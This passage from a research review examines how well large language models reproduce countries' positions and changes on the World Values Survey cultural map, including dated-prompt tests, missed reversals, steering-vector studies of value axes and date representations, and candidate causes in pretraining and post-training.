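| Timing signal, 36 countries that moved | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The models matched countries' latest positions well. Without a country's name, their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the average country's latest position, and naming the country removed more than 60 percent of that error. The remaining error, averaged across the models, ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were also among the five least accurate, even though there is plenty of online text in their languages. With a few exceptions, the models also placed countries about as far apart as surveys do. The largest exception was Claude, which shrank the differences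 between countries on the traditional versus secular-rational axis by about a third.

These errors are still large compared with the changes the models would have to reproduce, so snapshot alignment doesn't guarantee change alignment. South Korea's two steps around its reversal, for example, add up to only 0.16 units. But a model can also place a country badly and still move it correctly, because an error that is the same at every date cancels out when one position is subtracted from another.

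To estimate which period a model describes when the prompt names no year, Daryani and colleagues looked for the survey closest to the model's answer. The latest survey was the closest for 36 percent of countries with Claude, 42 percent with GPT, 56 percent with Gemini and 58 percent with Qwen. On average, the closest survey was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

This lag is weaker evidence that the models' view of countries is out of date than it seems. The lag can't be negative, because no survey comes after the latest one, so random errors alone would produce a positive average. The median lag was zero for Gemini and Qwen. A constant bias could also produce a lag. If a model places every country slightly too far towards the traditional pole, its placements of countries that have become more secular will resemble their earlier positions.

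In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had already compared models with the survey's three latest waves, using 75 questions common to all three. They scored how closely a model's distribution of answers matched a country's. The match was closest for the latest wave, and they concluded that models reflect contemporary opinion.

The comparison covered only five to eight countries for each model, such as Australia, Germany and Japan. It used countries that the model already matched well in the latest wave, which biases the comparison towards that wave. The prompts also didn't name a year. A model with one fixed set of answers would match each new wave better than the last if the countries were moving towards those answers, and many rich countries have moved towards the self-expression values that models express by default. The result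 therefore doesn't show that the models can distinguish one decade from another.

### Direction, distance and timing

When the prompts did name years, all four models moved most countries in roughly the right direction, meaning within 90 degrees of it. That standard is generous because it only excludes movement that is at least partly backwards. When Daryani and colleagues tightened the limit to 45 degrees, the share of countries that met it fell to between 50 and 69 percent. Nearly all the countries had drifted the same way, so a model that pushed them all in that direction would do well on either standard.

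The models moved the ten directional countries about half to two-thirds as far as those countries moved in surveys. Across all 36 countries that moved, Gemini's median rate ratio was 0.82 and Qwen's was 0.90, and neither was clearly below 1. But this group includes countries that doubled back, whose small net displacement inflates the ratio. The models moved the four stable countries 16 to 75 percent further than those countries moved in surveys. Four countries are too few for a statistical test, and the figures measure only distance, so they don't show whether the extra movement was towards the modern corner of the map.

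The shuffling test separates general drift from knowledge of when a country changed. Gemini's average stepwise cosine was 0.40 with its steps in the right order and 0.28 with them shuffled, so most of its agreement with the surveys did not depend on timing. Qwen's average was 0.26 either way. Qwen moved the directional countries further than any other model, but nothing suggests that it placed the changes in the right years.

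Shuffling is a weak test for a country with three surveys, because its two steps can appear in only two orders, one of which is correct. The 14 countries with four surveys have three steps, which can appear in six orders. In those countries, the timing signal rose to 0.204 for Gemini, 0.158 for Claude and 0.101 for GPT, all distinguishable from zero, while Qwen's remained too small to distinguish from chance. When Daryani and colleagues instead left out nine countries with missing questions, only Gemini's signal remained distinguishable from zero. Gemini is therefore the only model with a timing signal in every version of the test, and its signal is modest. No single country's result was significant.

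The shuffling test exchanges periods within one country, so it also can't show whether a model gives different countries, such as Brazil and Romania, nearly the same path. Comparing the model's path for one country with the surveyed path of another, for every pair of countries, would test the one-path assumption more directly.

### Reversals

With six reversing countries and four models, there were 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. Daryani and colleagues counted a success if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the same survey as the country's, and if the combined length of its steps just before and after the turn was at least half that of the surveyed steps. The four successes were Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan.

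Seven of the 24 cases met the first condition, slightly fewer than the eight or so expected by chance, since a second step in a random direction would turn by at least 120 degrees a third of the time. In 12 cases, the models continued roughly straight, turning by less than 60 degrees, compared with about eight expected by chance. These comparisons are rough because the cases are not independent. They suggest that the models tend to keep going in the same direction, with little sign that the models as a group captured the reversals.

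South Korea provides the clearest examples. Its surveyed path turned by 129 degrees, mostly because of a change on the survival versus self-expression axis. GPT's path for the country turned by 2 degrees and Qwen's by 7, and each covered at least three-quarters of the surveyed distance. Both continued forward while the surveyed path turned back, as the one-path assumption predicts.

Claude turned more sharply than the other three models, but its steps were often too short. Its median turn at the surveyed reversals was 128 degrees, compared with 37 to 58 degrees for the others. For Zimbabwe it turned 150 degrees but covered 19 percent of the distance. For India it turned 162 degrees and covered 48 percent, narrowly missing the second condition. A slightly lower threshold would have raised the number of successes to five, and a slightly higher one would have cut it to two, because GPT's result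 for Indonesia and Gemini's for Jordan both passed at 54 percent.

Japan was the easiest case, and three of the four models made sharp turns for it. Daryani and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the four successes, but a pattern would be hard to establish from so few.

### Generic drift or a static picture

Two explanations could account for most of these errors. The models might shift every country towards secular and self-expression values as the date advances, which would be a version of the one-path assumption. Or they might represent each country as mostly static and adjust only slightly when the prompt names a different year, in which case they would underestimate change in any direction.

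A larger study gives more support to the static picture. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared opinions on the same question in the same country at two dates. Its 10,360 pairs cover 72 countries and come from World Values Survey and International Social Survey Programme data collected between 1985 and 2022. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Daryani and colleagues tested none of them.

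Saha and colleagues measured change by how many people would have to change their answers, and how far along the scale, to turn the old distribution into the new one. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means everyone moved from one end of the scale to the other. In Bangladesh, the share of people who thought army rule was a very bad way to govern fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018, while the share who thought it was very or fairly good rose from 7 to 39 percent. This change scores about 0.25, and Saha and colleagues classed scores of 0.20 or more as very strong.

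The test was limited to the three-quarters of questions on which a model's undated answer came closest to at least one survey, to avoid confusing ignorance of a country with ignorance of its history. Among the pairs where opinion had clearly shifted, both of the model's predictions were closer to the same survey in 80 to 87 percent of cases, and each was closer to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15 percent. Depending on the model, the predictions for the two years were identical in 10 to 56 percent of these pairs. When the predictions differed, they typically understated the change, and they understated larger changes more.

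Naming the year did little to help, improving the match for 20 to 44 percent of predictions and worsening it for a similar share. Daryani and colleagues also found almost no benefit, but they measured it only for the year of the latest survey, which the models may have defaulted to anyway. Saha and colleagues tested older years too, and found that naming one improved accuracy on average when opinion had changed very strongly, so dates do affect the models' predictions to some extent.

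Saha and colleagues also tried using the model's answer without a date as its prediction for both years. For pairs with little or moderate change, this was more often accurate than asking about each year separately, partly because their selection of questions favoured good undated answers. For pairs with strong change, the dated predictions were better. So the models do adjust somewhat for the date, but they also predicted a noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had barely changed.

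The differences between topics offer some support for generic drift. Where opinion had shifted strongly, the models predicted the right direction in 82 to 94 percent of cases for questions about family and life priorities, but in only about 50 percent for questions about democracy and social inequality, which is no better than chance. A model that always predicted liberalization would produce this result if attitudes to family life had mostly liberalized while political attitudes had moved both ways. Such a model would predict the wrong direction for the Bangladeshi shift towards army rule. But political opinion may also be harder to predict because it reacts to particular governments and crises, so the difference between topics doesn't prove that the models predict liberalization by default.

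A combination of the two explanations fits the evidence better than either alone. Suppose a model starts from a roughly current picture of a country and, for earlier dates, shifts it slightly towards traditional and survival values. It would get the broad direction of change right but underestimate the size. It would also show change in countries that were stable, miss most reversals and gain little from having its steps in the right order. Qwen3.6-Plus comes closest to this description. Gemini 3.6 Flash fits it less well because its steps contain some information about when particular countries changed.

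Only Qwen's average placement errors fit either explanation. A model that pushed countries too far along the path of modernization would place them too close to both the secular-rational and self-expression poles, as Qwen did. A model with an outdated picture of countries that have been modernizing would place them too close to both the traditional and survival poles, and none did. Claude and GPT placed countries too close to the self-expression pole but also too close to the traditional pole. Gemini also placed them too close to the traditional pole but had no bias on the axis between survival and self-expression.

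The errors in the traditional direction are small (just under 0.05 units), and Claude's is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when the prompt includes the year. They are still evidence against the idea that models exaggerate modernity everywhere. Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other within a country's score on an axis. Across all their answers, the models put the average acceptance of abortion at 4.1 on the ten-point scale, compared with 3.2 among survey respondents, which makes populations look more secular. But they also estimated that 35 percent of people would name independence as an important quality for children, when 50 percent of respondents did, and this error makes populations look more traditional. These comparisons are approximate because the models' and respondents' averages don't cover exactly the same mix of countries.

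### Gaps in the tests

Each country has so few surveys that a single one can decide the result. Indonesia and Zimbabwe have three each, and the whole reversal depends on the middle one. Survey samples also contain random error, so even a model that perfectly represented public opinion would not match every step between surveys.

The tests also cover only years with surveys, and a model's training text probably includes the published results and news reports about them. Without surveys to compare against, researchers can't score a model's answers about Indonesia in 1950 or 2050 in the same way. The existing results may therefore understate how strongly models assume one path when they lack facts.

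Researchers could run a cleaner test with new survey data by recording a model's predictions before the results become public. But the World Values Survey (2025) was still recruiting principal investigators for its eighth wave a year after launching it, and the wave's data were not available when Saha and colleagues finished their study.

Both studies also required immediate answers in a fixed format. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may contain historical information that simply mentioning the year does not bring out, which researchers can explore by examining the model's internal representations. The language of the prompt may also matter. Daryani and colleagues asked their questions in English. Liu and colleagues found that using the language of a country's own questionnaire brought models closer to its current opinions in more than 82 percent of their comparisons, although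 Tao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing the language did not help. Neither Liu's group nor Tao's tested whether changing the language improves a model's account of change over time.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since Daryani and colleagues ran their tests, but no published study has repeated the measurements on them. Saha and colleagues' study comes closest to a replication, and it found only limited evidence of progress. GPT-5.4 gave identical predictions for two different years less often than the other five models did, but it still underestimated how much opinion had changed.

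## Looking for the value axes inside a model

A model could give the same answers whether it represents secular values and self-expression values separately or as one thing, so researchers can't tell which it does from its answers to prompts. If the model's weights are public, they can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally. If the model represents the two axes separately, researchers should be able to shift its answers on one axis without changing its answers on the other.

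### Extracting a value direction

To find a direction for secular-rational values, researchers give a model pairs of texts that describe the same situation but end in opposite choices. For example, a company considers replacing its religious holidays with elective ones. One text ends with support for the new policy and the other with opposition to it. Researchers record the activations for both texts at the same layer and subtract one list from the other. The company and the holidays appear in both texts, so their effects largely cancel. Averaging the differences over many pairs removes more of what is peculiar to each situation:

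v = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here n is the number of pairs, aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the secular option in pair i, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the traditional one. The result, v, is a steering vector. To steer the model, researchers add it to the activations, h, while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The strength, α, sets how much of the vector is added to each activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two pairs gave differences of (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0). The vector would be their average, (0.3, −0.1), and a strength of 0.5 would add (0.15, −0.05) to every activation. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

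The vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets of options, not only the one researchers name it after. If the secular options also tend to favour personal choice over duty, the vector will contain some of that difference too.

### Steering three small models

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) applied this method to both axes of the values map. For the map's ten questions, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write scenarios set in families, workplaces and legal disputes, then selected 600 by hand. They used half to extract the vectors and the other half to test them. The models were Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with 4 billion each. All three are far smaller than the commercial models in the tests with dated prompts.

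Each model had to choose between options A and B. Dang and colleagues ignored any text it wrote and used the scores it gave the two letters as the next word. If z⁺ is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and z⁻ the score for its opposite, the probability of the first is e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻)). If z⁺ is 1.1 higher than z⁻, this probability is 0.75. They converted the probabilities to the scales of the original survey questions and then to positions on the map. Direct survey questions had worked badly. When the prompt contained a detailed national profile, Llama refused to answer 30 percent of them, and 40 percent of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10.

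Two human raters and an AI model checked the 300 test scenarios and approved 296 by majority vote. A survey of 65 Vietnamese people gave weaker support for the scenarios. Dang and colleagues compared each person's answers to the original questions with their choices in matching scenarios. They found a significant relationship for six of the ten questions, but one of the six, trust, had a negative correlation (−0.30). The scenarios therefore worked as intended for four questions on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, but for only one, on homosexuality, on the survival versus self-expression axis. A sample of 65 can easily miss a real relationship, but the measure used for the self-expression results has little support so far.

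To decide where to intervene, Dang and colleagues added the vector to one layer at a time at a strength of 0.2 and kept the four layers where answers changed most. These were layers 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama, 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen, and 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma. Increasing the strength moved the models further across the map until it reached 0.5 to 0.6, and increases beyond that had almost no additional effect. A negative strength moved the models in the opposite direction.

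The vectors rarely moved a model along only one axis. Dang and colleagues measured this with an entanglement ratio, which is the movement on the unintended axis divided by the movement on the intended one. A ratio of 0 would mean that the model moved only along the intended axis. If a vector meant to move a model towards secular-rational values moves it 0.20 units in that direction and 0.15 units towards self-expression, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

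They also combined steering with prompts that described a typical person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, based on each country's average survey answers. The table gives the ratios and the models' accuracy on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement ratio, vector alone | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
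| Entanglement ratio, vector and prompt | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Legal scenarios only, vector and prompt | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Workplace scenarios only, vector and prompt | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Global-MMLU, unsteered | 58.5% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| Global-MMLU, detailed prompt alone | 59.8% | 71.9% | 56.2% |
| Global-MMLU, vector alone | 56.1% | 70.7% | 56.4% |
| Global-MMLU, vector and prompt | 57.5% | 70.0% | 53.6% |

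Adding a prompt reduced the entanglement substantially in Llama but only slightly in the other two models. The workplace scenarios remained highly entangled in all three. Accuracy fell most in Gemma, and the prompt alone accounts for more than half of that drop.

The combination also brought the models closer to the surveyed positions of the four countries. Qwen's distance from Vietnam fell from 2.97 to 0.30 units, while Llama's distance from Mexico fell only from 2.65 to 2.05. The one failure was Gemma with Denmark, where in all three settings the model moved towards Denmark on the traditional versus secular-rational axis but away from it on the other axis. This can happen when a single push moves both axes and reaching the target requires moving them in different proportions.

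The prompts seem to contain a coding error. They describe a typical Mexican as "not at all happy" and a typical Dane as "not very happy", although people in both countries report high happiness. The survey codes "very happy" as 1, so someone probably read the scale backwards. If the same mistake affected the map positions, it would distort the survival versus self-expression axis, which is based on five questions, including the one about happiness.

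### Whether the coupling mirrors human values

Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.474, and suggest that the models' entanglement reflects this real relationship, which would be a sign of accurate learning. The correlation can be converted into an expected shift if the two axes have the same spread. A country one unit higher on one axis would then be, on average, 0.474 units higher on the other. A push of 0.20 towards secular-rational values should therefore bring about 0.09 units of self-expression, a ratio of 0.47. The models' ratios were 0.72 to 0.81, so the models moved about one and a half times as far on the second axis as expected from the human correlation.

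Different units could explain the gap. If countries were spread 1.6 times as widely on the survival versus self-expression axis as on the other, a push towards secular-rational values should produce a ratio of 0.474 × 1.6 = 0.76, close to what the models showed. But a push towards self-expression should then produce a ratio of only 0.474 / 1.6 = 0.30. Dang and colleagues report one ratio per model, without separating the two kinds of push or giving the spread of countries on each axis. If the ratio averages both kinds, the spreads would have to differ about threefold to explain the gap. The published map stretches the two axes by similar amounts (1.81 and 1.61), so a difference that large is unlikely but possible.

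The way the map positions are calculated may add to the coupling. Dang and colleagues weight all ten questions using a varimax factor analysis, which lets a question count towards both axes. Steering that changed only a model's answers about homosexuality could therefore move it on both. Rescoring the steered answers with Daryani and colleagues' simpler method, which counts each question towards only one axis, would show how much of the coupling comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

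The ratio also ignores the direction of movement. A model that became more secular and less self-expressive would get the same score as one that became more of both, although only the second fits the human correlation. At a strength of 0.2, the vector meant for self-expression moved Llama the wrong way in all three settings, by 0.17 to 0.26 units towards survival. It moved Qwen 0.15 units towards self-expression in workplace scenarios and 0.22 towards survival in legal ones, for an overall change of almost zero. A push in a random direction across the map would have a median ratio of 1, since it would be equally likely to move a model more on either axis. The observed ratios fall between that value and the 0.47 that the human correlation predicts. Dang and colleagues did not report results for random vectors, which would have helped to interpret the observed ratios.

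The two value vectors could also be largely the same vector, which a comparison with random vectors would not reveal. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested for this by building one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They scored every answer for both frameworks. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, naming a framework in the prompt raised its score and lowered the other's. But the vectors moved both scores in the same way, and the two vectors often produced word-for-word identical answers.

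Any two vectors can be split into a shared part, their average, and a specific part, half their difference. In Xu and Sun's models the specific part made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework. The method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it doesn't always produce interchangeable vectors.

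The same thing may have happened with the values map. The paths that Dang and colleagues drew for the two vectors nearly overlap, as they would if both vectors were mostly a shared preference for individual choice over obligation. This shared part can't be a general request to apply a framework, because Dang and colleagues compared two opposite choices, whereas Xu and Sun compared an instruction to use a framework with a neutral one. It could still come from the scenarios. In those about happiness, for example, people choose between happiness and duty, and duty also comes up in the scenarios about authority. A fair test would remove the shared part and check whether what remains of each vector moves only one axis.

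Some evidence suggests that models reproduce relationships between human values. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 20 values from Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite. Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted the average of all 20 so that a shared component wouldn't make them look alike. In a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the similarities between vectors built from average differences had a rank correlation of 0.46 with those the circle predicts, and the best method reached 0.51. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, these correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33.

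*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in behaviour. Steering models towards moral concerns such as loyalty and authority also made their political answers more conservative, as psychologists would expect in people. These results make it plausible that some of the coupling between the map's axes reflects human data, but they don't explain why the coupling would be stronger than the human correlation. Also, all three models that Dang and colleagues tested had been instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning weakened the human pattern in the Schwartz study.

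### Why a coupled axis is not a path through time

A model could link the two axes without encoding an assumption that societies modernize. The vectors came from scenarios that name no country or year, and a negative strength reverses their effect, so they contain no information about which end comes first. Someone who believed that secular societies are usually tolerant, and that the world is becoming less secular and less tolerant, would link the axes the same way. Entanglement therefore supports only the claim that models treat the two axes as one line.

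That claim would still matter, because a single diagonal line conflicts with the two phases of revised modernization theory, in which secular-rational values rise first and self-expression values later. For example, a hypothetical country might gain 0.40 units of secular-rational values and 0.05 of self-expression in the first phase, and the reverse in the second. It would end up 0.45 units higher on both axes, so its start and end points would lie on a diagonal, but its path between them would turn sharply. Halfway through, it would have gained 0.40 on one axis and 0.05 on the other, while a model that had learned only the diagonal would put both gains at about 0.22.

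The diagonal would be just as wrong for the former communist countries, which are secular but emphasize survival over self-expression. A model that placed countries only along that diagonal would have to represent them as either less secular or more self-expressive than they are.

The tested models are not limited to one line in this strict sense. The large commercial models place most countries fairly accurately on both axes, as the tests with dated prompts showed. Even the small Qwen model came within about 0.6 units of all four target countries, including fairly secular Vietnam and much more religious Mexico, when Dang and colleagues combined steering with a prompt. This shows that Qwen can give answers off the diagonal, but not that it had already learned the countries' positions, because the researchers put the countries' survey answers into the prompt and tuned the steering strength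 for each country. The coupling seems to affect a general push towards a set of values more than the description of a particular place.

### How models store knowledge of particular cultures

A model can therefore have a coupled value direction and still hold separate facts about Vietnam and Mexico. Research on those facts mostly uses questions about everyday life, such as holidays, food and names, and is only indirect evidence about values.

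In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) examined which cultures a model draws on when it answers. For instance, they asked a model about the most popular domestic holiday destination in Greece. They then copied the activations behind its answer into a second prompt that asked for a list of related items, and the model produced names such as Crete, Rhodes and Istanbul. They repeated this for 14 cultures and measured how much of each culture's distinctive material also appeared for the others.

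The overlap was uneven and was often between neighbours. For example, distinctive Chinese material appeared under South Korea, and Iranian material under Azerbaijan. In a multiple-choice test, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 35 to 44 percent of the questions correctly on average. Their wrong answers came slightly more often from the same region, or from a culture with a large presence in training data, than from other cultures. Cultures with little training text, such as Ethiopia and Assam, showed less overlap. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models having little distinctive material about those cultures.

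A model could appear to have learned a single path of modernization when it is only borrowing facts from neighbouring countries. If it fills gaps in what it has learned about Azerbaijan with facts about Iran, its accounts of the two countries will change together even if it has learned no general pattern of modernization. The resemblance should then be strongest within regions, whereas a model that had learned one path for all countries would also make distant countries resemble each other.

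Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often have local knowledge they don't use. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. To find where this difference arises, Veselovsky and colleagues copied activations between prompts in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Copying activations in the middle-to-late layers, roughly 23 to 30, made local answers more likely.

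They also extracted vectors by taking the activations for a question preceded by a statement such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracting the activations for the question alone. With Turkish prompts, the vector raised the share of culturally appropriate answers from 56 to about 70 percent, compared with 91 percent when the prompt named the country. A vector extracted from questions about personal names also worked for questions about cities. Even an average of the other countries' vectors raised the Turkish figure to 68 percent, which is tentative evidence of a general direction for "answer as a local would".

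*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) offers a related explanation for cultural errors. The 18 open models it tested represented knowledge of different mythologies internally but suppressed it when producing an answer. The same model can have both this problem and the overlap that Yu and colleagues found. So if a model's answers fail to reproduce a reversal in cultural change, the model may still represent the relevant history.

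### The missing date direction

To connect the value axes to time, researchers would have to extract a direction for dates and measure its angle to the value directions. None of the studies described here has done this, but several have looked for representations of dates inside models.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple method to find a forward-in-time direction inside a model. It averages the model's activations for each year from 1990 to 2024, then averages the steps from each year to the next. The study did this in five languages, including Arabic and Hausa. The method works only if the steps point in similar directions, and other work suggests the path they form may curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted a curve to the release years of songs, films and books. Pushing a model's activations along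 this curve had some success in changing the year the model gave for a work, but the best layer to push at depended heavily on the target year. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found about 40 internal features for each year from 2020 to 2024, but amplifying them did not reliably change the model's answers.

A model may also have more than one representation of time. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In 1960 there" and checked whether they continued in the past tense. In OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction that controls this choice. When they asked a model directly what year it was, they found no consistent mechanism behind the answer. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6 percent of tests but shifted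 the year implied by the model's verb tenses in only 1.7 percent. In the early layers, the tense direction also responded to four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so a researcher who measured the angle between it and a tolerance direction could be comparing tolerance with large numbers rather than with time.

*Time Travel Engine*, by An, Liu and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the missing experiment because it tests how shifting a model's representation of era affects the values it expresses. They extracted vectors for three earlier eras of Chinese and of English by subtracting the modern era's activations from each earlier era's. Asked how one should live, an unsteered version of Qwen answered that everyone's life is unique. Steered with the vector for ancient Chinese, it named filial piety and reverence as the two most important things and cited the *Book of Rites*.

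This shift from individual choice to family duty is weak evidence for the one-path assumption. Filial piety was central to classical Chinese ethics, so the answer may just be historically accurate. The eras also span centuries, while survey records cover four decades. The vectors contain a lot of writing style as well. The model answered in classical Chinese, and with the English vectors it wrote "thou shalt". When An and colleagues removed the main stylistic component from the vectors for the oldest era, the answers contained more references to later times. For that era, at least, they could not cleanly separate the date from the writing style.

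A better experiment would keep the style constant and vary only the year. Researchers could give a model the same modern sentence about Pakistan, dated first 1997 and then 2018, and subtract the activations. Repeating this for many sentences and countries would give a date direction for each country. They would then remove the part that the two value directions share and calculate the cosine between each date direction and what remains of each value direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. But activations are not spread evenly across those dimensions, so a fairer comparison would use directions for unrelated contrasts, such as a preference for football over cricket.

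An average angle would prove little, because most surveyed countries became more secular and self-expressive, so even a perfectly informed model should show some alignment between later dates and those values. The differences between countries are more informative. On obedience in children, for example, later dates would point in opposite directions for Australia and Pakistan in a model that had learned the survey record, but in the same direction in a model with the one-path assumption. Researchers could then add the average date direction to activations for undated prompts and see whether the model's answers moved across the map. If the answers also moved towards the secular and self-expressive corner for countries whose surveyed values had stayed the same or reversed, that would be direct evidence of a path inside the model.

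## Tracing the pattern to pretraining text or later training

Even clear evidence of a single path inside a model would not show how the model acquired it. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) trace models' cultural leanings to both pretraining and the human feedback that follows it. How much each stage contributes matters in practice, because revising post-training costs a developer far less than assembling a new corpus and pretraining again.

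Most research on causes concerns a related but different pattern, in which models give self-expressive and often secular answers when a prompt names no country. The same cause might also make models' answers about specific countries shift in that direction as the date advances, but it might not. For example, post-training could make a model's default answers very secular without changing what the model learned about Jordan's history in pretraining.

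### Five candidate causes

| Candidate cause | What should follow if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Most of the corpus is recent, and much of it is English | Models that learn from older text, or from other languages, give different answers even before post-training |
| The corpus contains stories of progress and development | Removing the stories weakens the pattern, even if the remaining text is just as recent and just as English |
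| The corpus contains published survey results | Models describe surveyed countries and years well, and comparable ones without surveys worse |
| Human raters and written principles favour certain answers | The pattern appears or grows during post-training, and differs between models that share only their pretraining |
| The questionnaire format produces the answers | The pattern weakens when researchers reword the questions or ask for advice instead |

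English makes up 46 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to Tunguz's *AI Worldviews* (2026). The stories in the second row express what the sociologist Arland Thornton calls developmental idealism, the belief that modern society is good and attainable.

The one-path assumption probably doesn't come from survey results in the corpus. Surveys record reversals, so a model that had memorized the results and used them would reproduce those reversals. But the models that Daryani and colleagues tested with dated prompts missed most of the reversals.

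### Effects of the questionnaire

The questionnaire format doesn't seem to explain models' default answers. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a test in which 16 leading models took the same political questionnaire dozens of times. Changing the order and wording of the questions barely affected the results.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) made a bigger change by turning 55 WVS questions into requests for advice. For example, the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Claude Sonnet 4 took much the same tolerant and egalitarian positions in its advice as in its survey answers. Claude also scored its own advice, which could have biased the result, but a human coder who checked 40 of the scores agreed with them closely.

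Pourdavood also removed the instruction that told Claude it was completing a survey. Claude's refusals rose from 15 to 44 percent of responses, but its answers changed little. On the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98.

These tests all concern a model's own opinions, so the format could still matter for dated prompts.

### Models from different laboratories

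If post-training matters, laboratories that do it differently should produce models that give different answers. On 25 June 2026, The Economist published a test of 25 models on the map's two axes. Most fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter, generally further from the centre than the countries there, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article at length.

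A model's maker was a poor predictor of its position. Tunguz points out that GPT-4o, from OpenAI in San Francisco, and R1, from DeepSeek in Hangzhou, were almost in the same place. R1 and V4 Flash, both from DeepSeek, were at opposite ends of the traditional versus secular-rational axis. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, combined strong self-expression values with traditional ones.

Tunguz attributes the gap between the two DeepSeek models to different post-training. But the models belong to different generations, and DeepSeek may also have changed its pretraining corpus. The gap still shows that training on largely English web text doesn't put every model in the same position.

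Models seem to vary more on the secular axis than on the self-expression axis. The five GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested all leaned towards self-expression values but differed in how secular they were, and The Economist's test shows a similar pattern. This may be because nearly all developers share whatever produces self-expression values, such as English web text or training against harmful answers, while a model's position on the secular axis depends on choices that differ between developers and versions. Grok's position shows that a model's default answers can be high on one axis and low on the other.

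The developer's nationality appears to matter little. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, using a questionnaire on moral concerns and 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are justifiable. Only two of the 19, on abortion and homosexuality, are among the ten questions that determine positions on the map's two axes, so the 19 can't place the models on the map.

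All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, having a Chinese developer reduced this tilt by about a tenth. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese also reduced it only slightly. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American ones did, although the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values.

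A model can resemble Americans more than Chinese people without resembling Americans especially closely. When Pourdavood compared Claude's answers with those of 89 countries, Germany's were the most similar and the United States ranked fourteenth.

Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. They suggest that models pick up English speakers' values from English text, and that training models to be harmless favours answers Americans also favour, though they doubt that harmlessness explains the WVS results. Another possibility is distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models.

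Distillation makes it harder to tell whether the pattern comes from pretraining text or later training. Suppose OpenAI's raters reward GPT for tolerant answers and another company trains a model on those answers. The second model could learn the raters' preferences from its training text, before any raters had judged its own answers. The same could happen when chatbots' answers end up on web pages that developers later collect for pretraining.

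### Written principles as a cause

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Pourdavood tested whether this method reduces cultural bias or adds to it, using 55 questions on which countries disagree strongly. Pourdavood calculated Claude's position on both axes from some of these questions.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.881 on the survival versus self-expression axis, slightly above all 90 countries. Denmark had the highest country score, at 1.869. The model scored only 0.438 on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, close to Germany's 0.405. These scores are in standard deviations across countries, so they can't be compared with positions on the published map.

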